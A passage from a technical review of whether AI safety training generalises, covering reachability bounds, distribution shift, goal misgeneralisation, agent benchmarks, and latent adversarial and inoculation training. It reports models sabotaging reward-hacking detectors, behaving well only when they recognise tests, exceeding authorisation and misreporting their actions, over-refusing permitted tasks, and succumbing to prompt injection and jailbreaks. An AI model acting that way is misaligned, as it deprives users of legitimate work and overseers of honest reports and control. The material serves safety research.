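Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) find in *GenCtrl* that language models are seldom fully controllable, even on simple tasks, which looks like the opposite conclusion. An output is reachable if some input leads to it from one starting point. A model is controllable over a set of outputs if users can reach all of them from every starting point, and the experiments relax this to at least 90% of starting points.

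The method estimates reachable sets by sampling. The researchers divide the possible results into $N$ categories, such as ten bands of formality, then draw requests at random and record which categories appear. A category with probability at least $p$ fails to appear in $m$ independent requests with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing any of the $N$ categories is at most $N(1-p)^m$, so the sample is large enough to keep that chance below $\delta$ when

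$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

There must also be at least $N$ requests. For ten categories, $p$ = 5% and $\delta$ = 5%, $N$ is 104. The formula does not depend on the network, so it works for any model. A second theorem gives the number of starting points to sample.

In one task, users asked three small models for a story with a given level of formality, and an automatic scorer rated the result. If the rating didn't match the request, the user told the model how far off the story was, for up to five turns. The starting points were unrelated conversation openings. None of the models was fully controllable without examples in the prompt. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were, but SmolLM3-3B was not.

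Results on other tasks were equally mixed. When users asked for either an even or an odd number, again with five examples, only Qwen3-4B was fully controllable. When they asked for a sentence with a given average word length, Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the requested range, SmolLM3-3B 18% and Qwen3-4B 7%. Larger Qwen models did better on three tasks, so poor control may partly reflect limited ability.

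The two studies are consistent because they measured different things. Bhargava and colleagues searched for the best prompt of any form, and it had to work from only one starting text. Cheng and colleagues drew requests from fixed templates and required the same results from almost all starting points. They also targeted properties of a whole answer, which are harder to control than one token.

If one prompt in a billion makes a model produce some forbidden sentence, a good search might find such a prompt and prove the sentence reachable. A random sample of 104 prompts would almost certainly miss it, and the resulting estimate, that the sentence has less than a 5% probability for prompts sampled that way, would be correct.

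A developer who wants to keep a model out of a forbidden region needs to know about the worst prompt as well as the typical one. The GenCtrl experiments set $p$ at 5%, so an output that appears in 1% of requests could be missing from the estimated set without breaking the guarantee. With two categories, safe and unsafe, and 95% confidence, the formula requires 72 requests to detect an unsafe rate of 5%, about 37,000 for 1 in 10,000, and 3.7 million for 1 in a million. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees do not transfer to new input distributions, so even the largest sample does not cover prompts chosen in another way. They name estimating reachable sets under adversarial inputs as a possible future use.

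### Predicting harm from the activations

A different approach works backwards from the forbidden region. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) adapts the backward reachable tube from control theory to estimate, before the harmful words appear, which activations lead to a harmful completion.

The tube in its original sense would be almost empty for a language model, because the model can nearly always stop writing. Karnik and Bansal instead compute the tube for a model that runs uninterrupted and always picks the most likely token. An activation belongs to this tube if the model, continuing from it, will write something harmful.

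They take the activation $z_t$ at layer 20 for the latest token as the state. A text classifier estimates the probability that the text so far is offensive, and $\ell(z_t)$ is 0.5 minus that probability, so zero or less means failure. The value function is the lowest score still to come:

$$V(z_t)=\min_{\tau\ge t}\ell(z_\tau).$$

The tube is the set where $V\le 0$. If the scores over four tokens are 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, then $V$ is −0.2 at the first three tokens, which gives a warning two tokens before the failure at the third. At the last token $V$ is 0.1, because the failure has passed.

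The researchers trained a network to predict $V$ from the activation alone, using each model's own answers to a large set of prompts. They trained one version by passing the lowest score backwards from token to token, as in the example. For a simpler version, they labelled every token with the score of the finished text. In the example, every label would be 0.1, so the labels would not show the temporary failure.

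On Llama2-7b, the first version flagged 98.5% of unsafe completions but also 25% of safe ones. The simpler version flagged 96% and 16%. On one test set, about 14% of this model's answers were unsafe. At that rate, about 39% of the first version's alarms would be correct, and about half of the simpler version's. Across the models tested, the first version gave 7 to 10 tokens of warning on average.

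Karnik and Bansal also used the predictions to intervene. When $V$ fell below a threshold, they made a small change to the activation to raise $V$. Among prompts that had led to unsafe answers, between 54% and 85% now led to safe ones, depending on the model. The remaining 15% to 46% still led to unsafe answers. With the intervention, answers were usually somewhat less relevant to the prompt.

If $V$ were exact, every activation outside the tube would lead to a completion without offensive text, for that model, under greedy decoding and up to the chosen length. The learned boundary is an estimate, and the missed completions show that it is sometimes wrong. Unlike the certified bounds for small controllers, it is not designed to err only by marking safe states as unsafe.

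Two simplifications limit even an exact $V$. The model's next words depend on stored information about all earlier tokens, but the method keeps only one activation vector. Two texts could produce the same vector at one token and then continue differently, so no function of that vector could be right about both. Random sampling adds a similar problem, because one state can lead to both safe and unsafe text, so a boundary could give at most a probability of harm.

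The guarantee would also cover only what the classifier labels as harmful. The classifier was trained on tweets to detect offensive language, so it may score polite instructions for something dangerous as safe. The accuracy tests used the same classifier's output as the correct answers, so they measure how well the network predicts that output. Karnik and Bansal list misinformation, encouragement of self-harm and adaptive adversaries among the cases that still need work.

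## Does learned avoidance hold in new situations?

Even if nobody searches for a harmful prompt, a trained system will encounter situations that were not in its training, and a lack of violations in tests is weak evidence that it will be safe in them. In experiments on control tasks, penalised policies usually became less safe when the patient changed or the space was more crowded. Language-model agents have improved on unfamiliar benchmarks after training that scored the safety of whole trajectories, but the gains are uneven, and some models behave better when they detect a test.

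### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer freezes the coding agent after training, gives it 3,000 random tasks from the training distribution, and finds that it never edits its tests. If the agent has an independent probability $p$ of editing its tests on each task, the chance of seeing no edits is $(1-p)^{3000}$. That chance drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.1%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher. In general, the 95% upper limit after $n$ trials with no edits is about $3/n$ (the rule of three).

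The calculation is valid only for a fixed policy. A period of training without violations is weaker evidence, because every update changes the policy and the record covers many versions. Choosing a version because it passed weakens the evidence further. A policy that edits its tests in 0.1% of tasks has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-task test by luck. A developer who tests 20 such versions, each on fresh tasks, has a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass.

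The tasks must also be independent. If all 3,000 come from 30 software projects, and the agent either cheats throughout a project or not at all, the developer has in effect run only 30 trials. The agent could then be cheating in up to about 10% of projects.

Even a well-run test covers only its own mix of situations. Let $P(s)$ be the frequency of situation $s$ in training and in the test, $Q(s)$ its frequency in deployment, and $v(s)$ the rate at which the policy enters the forbidden region there. The overall rate in deployment is

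$$\sum_s Q(s)\,v(s)=\sum_s \frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}\,P(s)\,v(s)\;\le\; w\sum_s P(s)\,v(s),\qquad w=\max_s\frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}.$$

The limit therefore grows in proportion to $w$, the largest factor by which any situation is more common in deployment than in training. If $w$ is 10, a limit of 0.1% becomes 1%. If $w$ is 1,000, it becomes 100% and rules nothing out.

For example, suppose that one in 1,000 training tasks has a faulty test that no honest program can pass, compared with one in 20 deployment tasks. Then $w$ is 50 and the limit is 5%. The limit needs to be this high because an agent that cheats on exactly these tasks would cheat on 5% of its tasks in deployment. It would still have a 5% chance of a clean record, because a random sample of 3,000 tasks has a 5% chance of containing no faulty tests. To bring the limit back to 0.1%, the developer would need about 150,000 clean trials.

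For a situation that never occurs in training, $P(s)$ is zero, so the ratio is infinite and the limit no longer applies. If 2% of deployment tasks are of a kind absent from training, no number of clean trials can bring the limit below 2%. Only tests in new situations can measure what the policy does in those tasks.

### New maps, patients and crowds

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) reports early experiments in small grid worlds where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. Agents that performed perfectly on their training layouts could still fail on new ones, and standard agents sometimes entered the lava even after training on 1,000 layouts.

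Two simple additions made these catastrophes much rarer. One was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks so that one network's mistake matters less. The other was a blocking classifier, a network that blocks actions it predicts will cause a catastrophe. But similar methods did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun, a more complex platform game. This may be because networks trained on the same levels often make the same mistakes on new ones, which averaging doesn't remove. Disagreement between the ensemble's members was still a useful warning, as it helped predict whether a catastrophe was a few steps away.

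Newer algorithms have the same weakness. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained agents to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients, who differed in traits the agents could not observe, such as insulin sensitivity. They compared eight algorithms for keeping cost within a limit, including several with adaptive penalties. They trained each policy on one patient and tested it on nine others.

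The main measure was time in range, the share of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, with a target above 80%. The second was a risk index for dangerous highs and lows, with a target below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on average with the training patients. None met either target with new patients. Time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points for those seven, or two to three hours a day. The eighth algorithm never learned to control glucose, so its performance could not drop much.

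Training on one patient is an extreme case because it never rewards a policy for handling differences between patients. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the gap would remain after training on ten or a hundred patients. A developer could have run the policy on the training patient for thousands of simulated days without learning anything about this gap.

The researchers also tried a shield, a separate check that forecasts a patient's glucose after each likely recommendation and makes recommendations with dangerous forecasts less probable. Among type 2 patients with insulin pumps, it raised time in range for one Lagrangian algorithm by 14 percentage points, to 93%. The shield may transfer better than the policy because its forecasting model adjusts to each patient from recent readings, while the policy's weights stay fixed. It was less reliable for type 2 patients without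 pumps, where two algorithms gained less than one percentage point and glucose levels became more variable with three.

In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained teams of three simulated robots and tested them with up to 21 robots or obstacles on a map of the same size. Going from three robots to 21 raises the number of pairs that could collide from 3 to 210, so robots encounter several neighbours at once far more often than in training.

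The comparison included fixed penalties of three sizes, a penalty that grew during training, and Lagrangian methods. All the learned policies became unsafe as the number of robots increased. The researchers' own method stayed almost perfectly safe. It uses a learned planner to set short-term targets, then a fixed formula to adjust each robot's motion so that it keeps its braking distance from its nearest neighbours.

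A further test shows that the safety came from the formula. With the original number of robots, a simple controller that only drove towards the goal kept between 32% and 74% of robots safe, depending on the environment. Adding the formula to this controller, without any learning, raised this to between 97% and almost 100%. The formula works in a crowd because it recalculates a safe motion from the current positions, so it doesn't depend on a learned response carrying over. However, it requires a model of how the robots move, and Guo and colleagues consider it less suitable for tasks that involve physical contact.

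### Learning the wrong rule

A policy may fail in a new situation because it lacks skill there. An agent might step into lava because it misreads an unfamiliar layout. A policy may also fail because it learned a rule that kept it out of the forbidden region in training only by coincidence. In this second case, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation, the system is still competent in the new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

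The best-known example also comes from CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and running to the end had earned the same reward in training.

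Avoidance can go wrong in the same way. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a game in which an agent collects apples and can pick up shields to protect itself from monsters that chase it. Training episodes were so short that monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. It had learned to value shields in themselves, rather than only as protection, as the designers intended.

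The intended rule for the coding agent is never to edit the tests. Suppose that, in training, every test is in a folder called "tests" and a detector always compares the files afterwards. An agent would then score equally well if it followed the intended rule, never edited anything in that folder, or left tests alone only when it expected a comparison. This is the underspecification that Fel and colleagues described, and more training tasks of the same kind would not remove it. The three rules lead to different behaviour only when a test is in another folder or the detector doesn't compare the files.

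A system may enter the lava because it misinterprets a new layout or because it learned the wrong rule, and the two failures call for different remedies. A more capable network may interpret new layouts better and so enter the lava less often. Greater capability will not correct a wrong rule, though, and may make the system better at following that rule. Researchers can't tell from an overall failure rate which problem a system has. They need tests that change one feature of a situation at a time.

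### Agents on unfamiliar benchmarks

Some evidence from language models is more encouraging. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents that use tools, and scored each whole trajectory against a checklist covering which tools the agent called, what inputs it gave them, whether its final answer was safe, and whether it helped the user. Simple programs checked almost all the items. Training used GRPO, so low-scoring trajectories received negative updates, much as they would under a penalty.

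The training set had 2,353 synthetic tasks, 2,000 of them harmful. The table shows risk scores on four existing benchmarks before and after training, where lower is safer. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that an agent will process, to divert it from its task.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied safety failures (Agent-SafetyBench) | 61.1 → 16.3 | 59.3 → 21.0 | 54.7 → 40.4 |
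| Malicious requests (AgentHarm) | 52.9 → 0.0 | 57.8 → 0.0 | 23.6 → 2.5 |
| Injection through a tool's output (InjecAgent) | 5.5 → 0.1 | 2.9 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.0 |
| Injection through the prompt (Agent Security Bench) | 91.3 → 47.3 | 99.0 → 78.0 | 69.5 → 69.8 |
| Average | 52.7 → 15.9 | 54.8 → 24.8 | 37.1 → 28.2 |

The results varied widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. Training nearly eliminated compliance with openly malicious requests, which are probably the closest match to the training tasks. Injection through the prompt still succeeded in 47% to 78% of cases, and training made no difference to it for GLM-4.7-Flash. The benchmarks may also be more familiar to the models than they seem. Loye and colleagues took their 805 training tools from existing benchmarks and datasets, so some of the test tools may have appeared in training, although they did not use trajectories,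 labels or environment states from any benchmark.

Fine-tuning the models on examples of safe trajectories carried over less well. Injections through tool output became more successful in all three models, with the success rate for Qwen3-8B rising from 5.5% to 21.9%. Preference training with DPO gave Qwen3-14B an average risk of 11.8, less than half the checklist method's 24.8. But that low risk means little, because the model could barely use tools after training. Its score on an ordinary tool-use test fell from 85.3% to 0.2%.

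In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) had a second model compare pairs of trajectories for the same task and choose the safer and more appropriate one. This comparison can distinguish an agent that refuses at once from one that follows a harmful instruction for several steps before stopping. They trained on Agent-SafetyBench and tested on benchmarks with different tools and kinds of task.

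The results depended on how cautious each model was initially. For Qwen2.5-7B, the harm score on malicious requests fell from 0.18 to 0.09, and the success rate of injections through the prompt fell from 55% to 42%. Leaks of private information, which the training did not specifically target, fell from 32% to 26%. But Phi-4, which had refused 43% of harmless tasks, became less cautious. It refused only 19% of them after training, but its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09 and the success rate of injections through the prompt rose from 19% to 28%.

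Training that compares whole trajectories can change behaviour beyond the training tasks, but it may not always increase avoidance. If the judge also rewards helpfulness, an agent that refuses too much may learn to act more often, and some of its new actions will be harmful.

### Risky-looking and forbidden

A harm score can also fall because the system has learned the wrong rule, such as "refuse whatever looks dangerous". A system following this rule would do well both on a benchmark of openly malicious requests and on a test of plainly harmless tasks. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) therefore varies how risky a task looks separately from whether the agent has permission to do it.

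Each task has four versions with the same tools and similar steps: an ordinary harmless one, an openly harmful one, one that looks risky but is permitted, and one that looks routine but is forbidden. In an invented example of the third, an agent might have to delete thousands of customer records from a test copy whose owner has approved the deletion. In the fourth, the agent might have to tidy a folder and find only after opening it that the files belong to a team that has not agreed.

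The researchers tested 17 systems on 1,000 such families of tasks. The table gives a selection of the results for the two deceptive versions.

| System | Risky-looking, permitted: completed | Routine-looking, forbidden: safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
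| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 78.7% |

GPT-5.5 was safe on almost all the forbidden tasks that looked routine, so it was not simply reacting to alarming words. But it completed fewer than a third of the permitted tasks that looked risky. The uncensored version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 90% of these and the ordinary version 37%, which suggests that the ordinary version failed mostly because of caution rather than lack of ability. Removing that caution also lowered safety from 97% to 66%.

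The safety column can overstate learned avoidance, because an agent that does nothing counts as safe. SmolLM3-3B was safe on 79% of the forbidden tasks, but it completed hardly any permitted ones, so much of its apparent avoidance may be incompetence. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. An automatic judge rated each trajectory from 0 to 3, with 2 as the pass mark. Human ratings were within one point of the judge's in at least 91% of comparisons, but a one-point difference can turn a pass into a failure.

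Much of the caution seems unnecessary. Yang, Mi and colleagues trained a separate model to rewrite an agent's reasoning before each action, using what the agent had found out so far. With this addition, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the risky-looking permitted tasks, and its safety on routine-looking forbidden ones stayed at 99.5%. However, its safety across all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. These tests measure how finished systems behave, and companies seldom publish the details of their safety training, so the results cannot show how much of the caution comes from penalties on trajectories.

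### From chat to agentic work

Safety training can also fail to carry over from one kind of work to another. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied this at the AI company Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from the company's own training where such cheating was possible.

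At about the same time as the model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it began to misbehave in tests that had nothing to do with passing them. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals of its own. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

They then applied ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled chat conversations. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. A developer who had tested only conversations would have concluded that the training had worked. In the earlier formula, agentic tasks had a frequency of zero during safety training, so the chat results put no bound on the model's behaviour in agentic tasks.

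Rewarding models for cheating on code changed their behaviour in conversations and in sabotage tests, but safety training on conversations did not carry over to agentic work. This contrast may not hold elsewhere, because it comes from one study of models that the researchers had deliberately exposed to cheating. Still, it is consistent with the two benchmark studies above, where the training tasks were already agentic and the improvements carried over to other agentic tests. The researchers also found remedies, including a change to the training prompt called inoculation prompting, which the next section covers.

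### When a model recognises a test

The results of all these experiments carry over to deployment only if the system behaves there as it does in tests. A language model may be able to tell a test from deployment, since test scenarios often contain implausible details or conveniently placed opportunities to misbehave.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied this problem with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025). They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against deception before acting. The aim was to reduce covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

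That is about a thirtyfold reduction in unfamiliar situations, and it is among the strongest published evidence that learned avoidance can generalise. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models getting better at recognising tests.

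Suppose, as an invented example, that a model never acts covertly when it believes it is in a test, does so in 2% of cases that seem real, and recognises 80% of tests. Researchers would measure a rate of 0.4%, but the rate in deployment would be 2%. Cases that seem real make up a fifth of the tests and all of deployment, so $w$ is 5. If the model recognised every test, the measured rate would be zero, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

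Avoidance that depends on recognising a test may also be a case of goal misgeneralisation. Penalties apply only in training, so a policy that avoids the forbidden region only in situations that resemble training or testing can score as well as one that always avoids it. The study does not show that the models had learned such a rule, but a low rate of covert actions in recognisable tests does not rule it out.

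Tests can still reveal failures. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of what it found in internal tests. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in these tests. It sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user, and in some tests it gave an inaccurate account of its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done.

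Published sources do not identify which training signals were at fault. OpenAI may not have penalised the behaviour, the penalties may have been too weak compared with the reward for finishing tasks, or the model may have learned an avoidance rule that did not fit the new tests. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company still had to investigate the root cause. OpenAI plans to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

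## Which training changes make avoidance hold more widely?

A penalty lowers the score of a bad trajectory but gives developers little control over what the network learns from it. To gain more control, some researchers train the network to behave well while they disturb its activations. Others request the bad behaviour in the training prompt, or confine what the network learns from bad examples to parameters that they later delete. In tests, these methods made unwanted behaviour rarer on prompts not used in training. But most require some advance knowledge of the behaviour, and several leave the network able to produce it when given the right prompt.

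### Training against disturbed activations

In ordinary adversarial training, developers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them, but the model may still fail on kinds of attack they did not find. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations instead of its prompts. Many prompts may move the activations in the same harmful direction, so training against that movement could protect the model from prompts nobody has tried.

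Write $f_\theta$ for the layers before the disturbance, $g_\theta$ for the layers after it, and $\delta_i$ for the disturbance on request $x_i$. If $y_i$ is the desired answer and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for predicting it, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner step finds the most damaging disturbance of size at most $\epsilon$. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model gives the desired answer anyway.

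Suppose a model refuses whenever a single score is above zero, and a harmful request scores 0.5. If a permitted disturbance can lower the score by 1, the model complies, so training has to raise the undisturbed score above 1. A jailbreak that lowers the score by 0.8 then fails, even if it looks nothing like the training prompts, but one that lowers it by 1.5 may still succeed. In a real network, the search for the worst disturbance during training can also miss it, so the method gives no guarantee.

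*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a targeted version of this training, in which the inner step searches for the disturbance that makes a particular harmful answer most likely. The paper combines it with refusal training and with similar disturbances to the vectors that represent the input tokens. The table shows how often attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded.

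| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Second model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Automated search for trigger words (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Gradient search for a suffix (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
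| Many harmful examples plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Refusal training alone made one attack more successful. With the disturbances, no attack succeeded more than 7% of the time, although training used none of these attacks. The full method took nine times as much computation as refusal training, and the model scored 2.6 points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The true success rates may be lower, because the automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, but the researchers could still jailbreak the model by hand.

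Unlike the targeted version, the untargeted min-max objective above doesn't need examples of harmful answers. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) uses this objective and reports better robustness to new attacks in both vision and language models. It also describes cases where robustness training made models less robust to new failures. Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two versions and found that the untargeted one gave similar protection against some attacks and much weaker protection against others.

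A later comparison by another group partly confirms these results. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) tested defences on four models against thirteen attacks. On three of the models, latent adversarial training was safer than their own method, which adjusts selected features while the model runs. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, the two were about equally safe, but latent adversarial training damaged the model's general usefulness markedly more. Latent adversarial training had also used about twice as much training data.

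### Requesting the behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting leaves bad examples in the training data and adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. Developers remove the instruction after training. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with Spanish answers in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered unrelated requests in English, though often still in capitals.

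The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training on three datasets, including one of insecure code, made misaligned answers to unrelated questions much rarer. The models still wrote insecure code, perhaps because the instruction described a broad trait and didn't mention that specific habit.

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2-7B on programs that cheated by hard-coding the result of a visible test. When the training prompts asked for programs that worked only on that test, the model later cheated less and wrote correct programs more often. With two of the four instructions they tried, it solved more problems than before training, even though every program in its training data cheated. It probably learned code syntax and how to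 follow instructions from those programs.

The wording of an instruction can matter a great deal. In a sycophancy test, Wichers and colleagues used the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct." Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

Inoculation prompting is already in commercial use. It was one of the remedies in Anthropic's study of reward hacking, and *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that the company has used it to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

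### Why a request can make a behaviour rarer

When a model trains on a fixed answer, each step raises the logit of the next token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave it. If the model has a 1% probability of starting its answer in Spanish, the push towards Spanish is 0.99. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises that probability to 95%, the push falls to 0.05. If the training answer is also in capitals, which the instruction does not cover, the push towards capitals stays close to 0.99.

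As with penalties, the update carries over to prompts that the network represents similarly. If prompts with and without the instruction have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the first step raises the logit for Spanish, the unwanted habit, by 0.04 on ordinary prompts and the logit for capitals, the desired habit, by 0.79. Without the instruction, both would have risen by 0.99. The model therefore learns little of the unwanted habit and most of the desired one, though it learns the desired habit more weakly than it would have without the instruction.

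Some experiments support this account. Tan and colleagues compared two similarly worded instructions, and only the one that described the flaws in the insecure code reduced misalignment. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training. In four cases, instructions that brought it out more strongly also tended to suppress it better later, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

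A fifth case fits less well, because using the instructions in training still reduced cheating even though none of them made the original Qwen-2-7B cheat. The instructions may have made cheating more likely but still too rare to appear in samples, though the paper does not establish this.

An experiment with invented facts also gave a mixed result. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that "Bob" answers in Spanish and "Alice" answers in capitals. "You are Bob" then reduced answers in Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, but "You are Alice" was much less effective at reducing answers in capitals.

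The benefit may also arise partly because a model that always trains with the same prompt ties what it learns to that prompt. Africa and Holmes cite work that attributes part of the benefit to this. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in the language C#, worked much worse.

### How the behaviour comes back

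If updates carry over by similarity, the unwanted behaviour should return on prompts that the network represents much like the training instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts whose activations were closer to those of the instruction brought back more of the behaviour, and that this closeness predicted the effect better than the wording did.

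Even harmless prompts can bring back the unwanted behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, and it later gave misaligned answers under several harmless system prompts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) notes that restoring or paraphrasing the instruction also revives the behaviour. Testing with only the default prompt would therefore overstate how widely the avoidance holds.

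Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduced this leakage with a small set of clean examples, which showed the desired behaviour without the unwanted one. The set was 5% of the data, repeated until it made up 25% of training. They gave these examples varied ordinary prompts and kept the inoculation instruction on all the others. In six combinations of model and trait, the unwanted behaviour appeared less often on prompts that did not request it. On average, the models also kept more of the desired behaviour than with plain inoculation.

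Missorting bad examples into the clean set increased leakage substantially, while missorting clean examples into the inoculated set did little harm. Developers should therefore add an example to the clean set only when they are confident it is clean. The models still misbehaved when a user asked them to.

Africa and Holmes tried to close that route as well by replacing the English instruction with a new token that users cannot type. They first trained only the token's vectors, on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the bad behaviour, so that the token came to stand for that behaviour. They then used the token as the instruction during fine-tuning and deleted it before deployment.

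The researchers compared the new method with that of Dymkiewicz and colleagues on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on reckless sports advice. When a user typed the English instruction, the model trained with the older method gave misaligned answers 32% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the new one. The new method made the behaviour harder to trigger but did not remove it from the model, because putting the token back restored it. The researchers also recovered much of the behaviour on two of the three models by using the model's weights to search for prompts.

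The new token did not help against sycophancy. The model agreed with wrong answers even without a trigger, so hiding the trigger made no difference.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) teaches the model what a new token means before the harmful fine-tuning. In one version, 17% of answers outside the fine-tuning topic were misaligned, compared with 41% without the method. Ordinary inoculation prompting did about as well outside the topic and better on the topic itself, so the extra training stage brought no clear advantage.

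### Recontextualisation and preventative steering

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, so an instruction to cheat can fill the training data with cheating. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) proposed recontextualisation, in which the model generates answers under a prompt that discourages cheating, and training then updates the weights as if the prompt had permitted cheating.

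If the coding agent edits its tests when the prompt forbids it and the detector misses the edit, an ordinary update would reinforce editing tests despite the prohibition. Recontextualisation instead uses a prompt that allows the edit when computing the update. This reinforces editing tests with permission, which should carry over less to prompts that forbid it. One drawback is that the agent's answers were generated from a different prompt than the one used in the update, so the usual policy gradient is no longer exact.

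Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced preventative steering, which replaces the instruction with a vector. Researchers can find the vector by subtracting the average activations in trajectories without the unwanted trait from the average in trajectories with it. They add the vector to the model's activations only during training. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) contrasts this with steering at inference time, which subtracts the vector whenever the model writes and leaves the weights unchanged.

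A simple model shows why adding a trait's vector during training can prevent the network from learning the trait. Suppose the trait's strength in the output is $w+s$, where $w$ comes from the weights and $s$ from the added vector, and the training examples show the trait at strength 1. Without the vector, training raises $w$ from 0 to 1. With $s=0.8$, training raises $w$ only to 0.2, which is the trait's strength once the developers remove the vector. With $s=1.5$, training would lower $w$ to −0.5, so too strong a vector could distort the network in the opposite direction.

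### Confining what bad examples teach

Concept ablation fine-tuning, by Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), removes a concept's direction from the activations during training, whereas preventative steering adds one. If the concept's activation is always zero, the weights that multiply it do not affect the output, so they receive no gradient and the network has to learn the task without them. The network may still learn the concept in another way, as the hiring program did in the earlier example when training blocked its gender unit.

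*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) describes a test of a similar technique called circuit ablation fine-tuning. The model initially showed an unwanted behaviour in 88% of cases. Setting the suspected features to zero while the model ran did not change that rate, but fine-tuning with them held at zero reduced it to 0%, with a modest loss on a programming benchmark. This is evidence for ablation only if the same fine-tuning without ablation would have left the behaviour in place.

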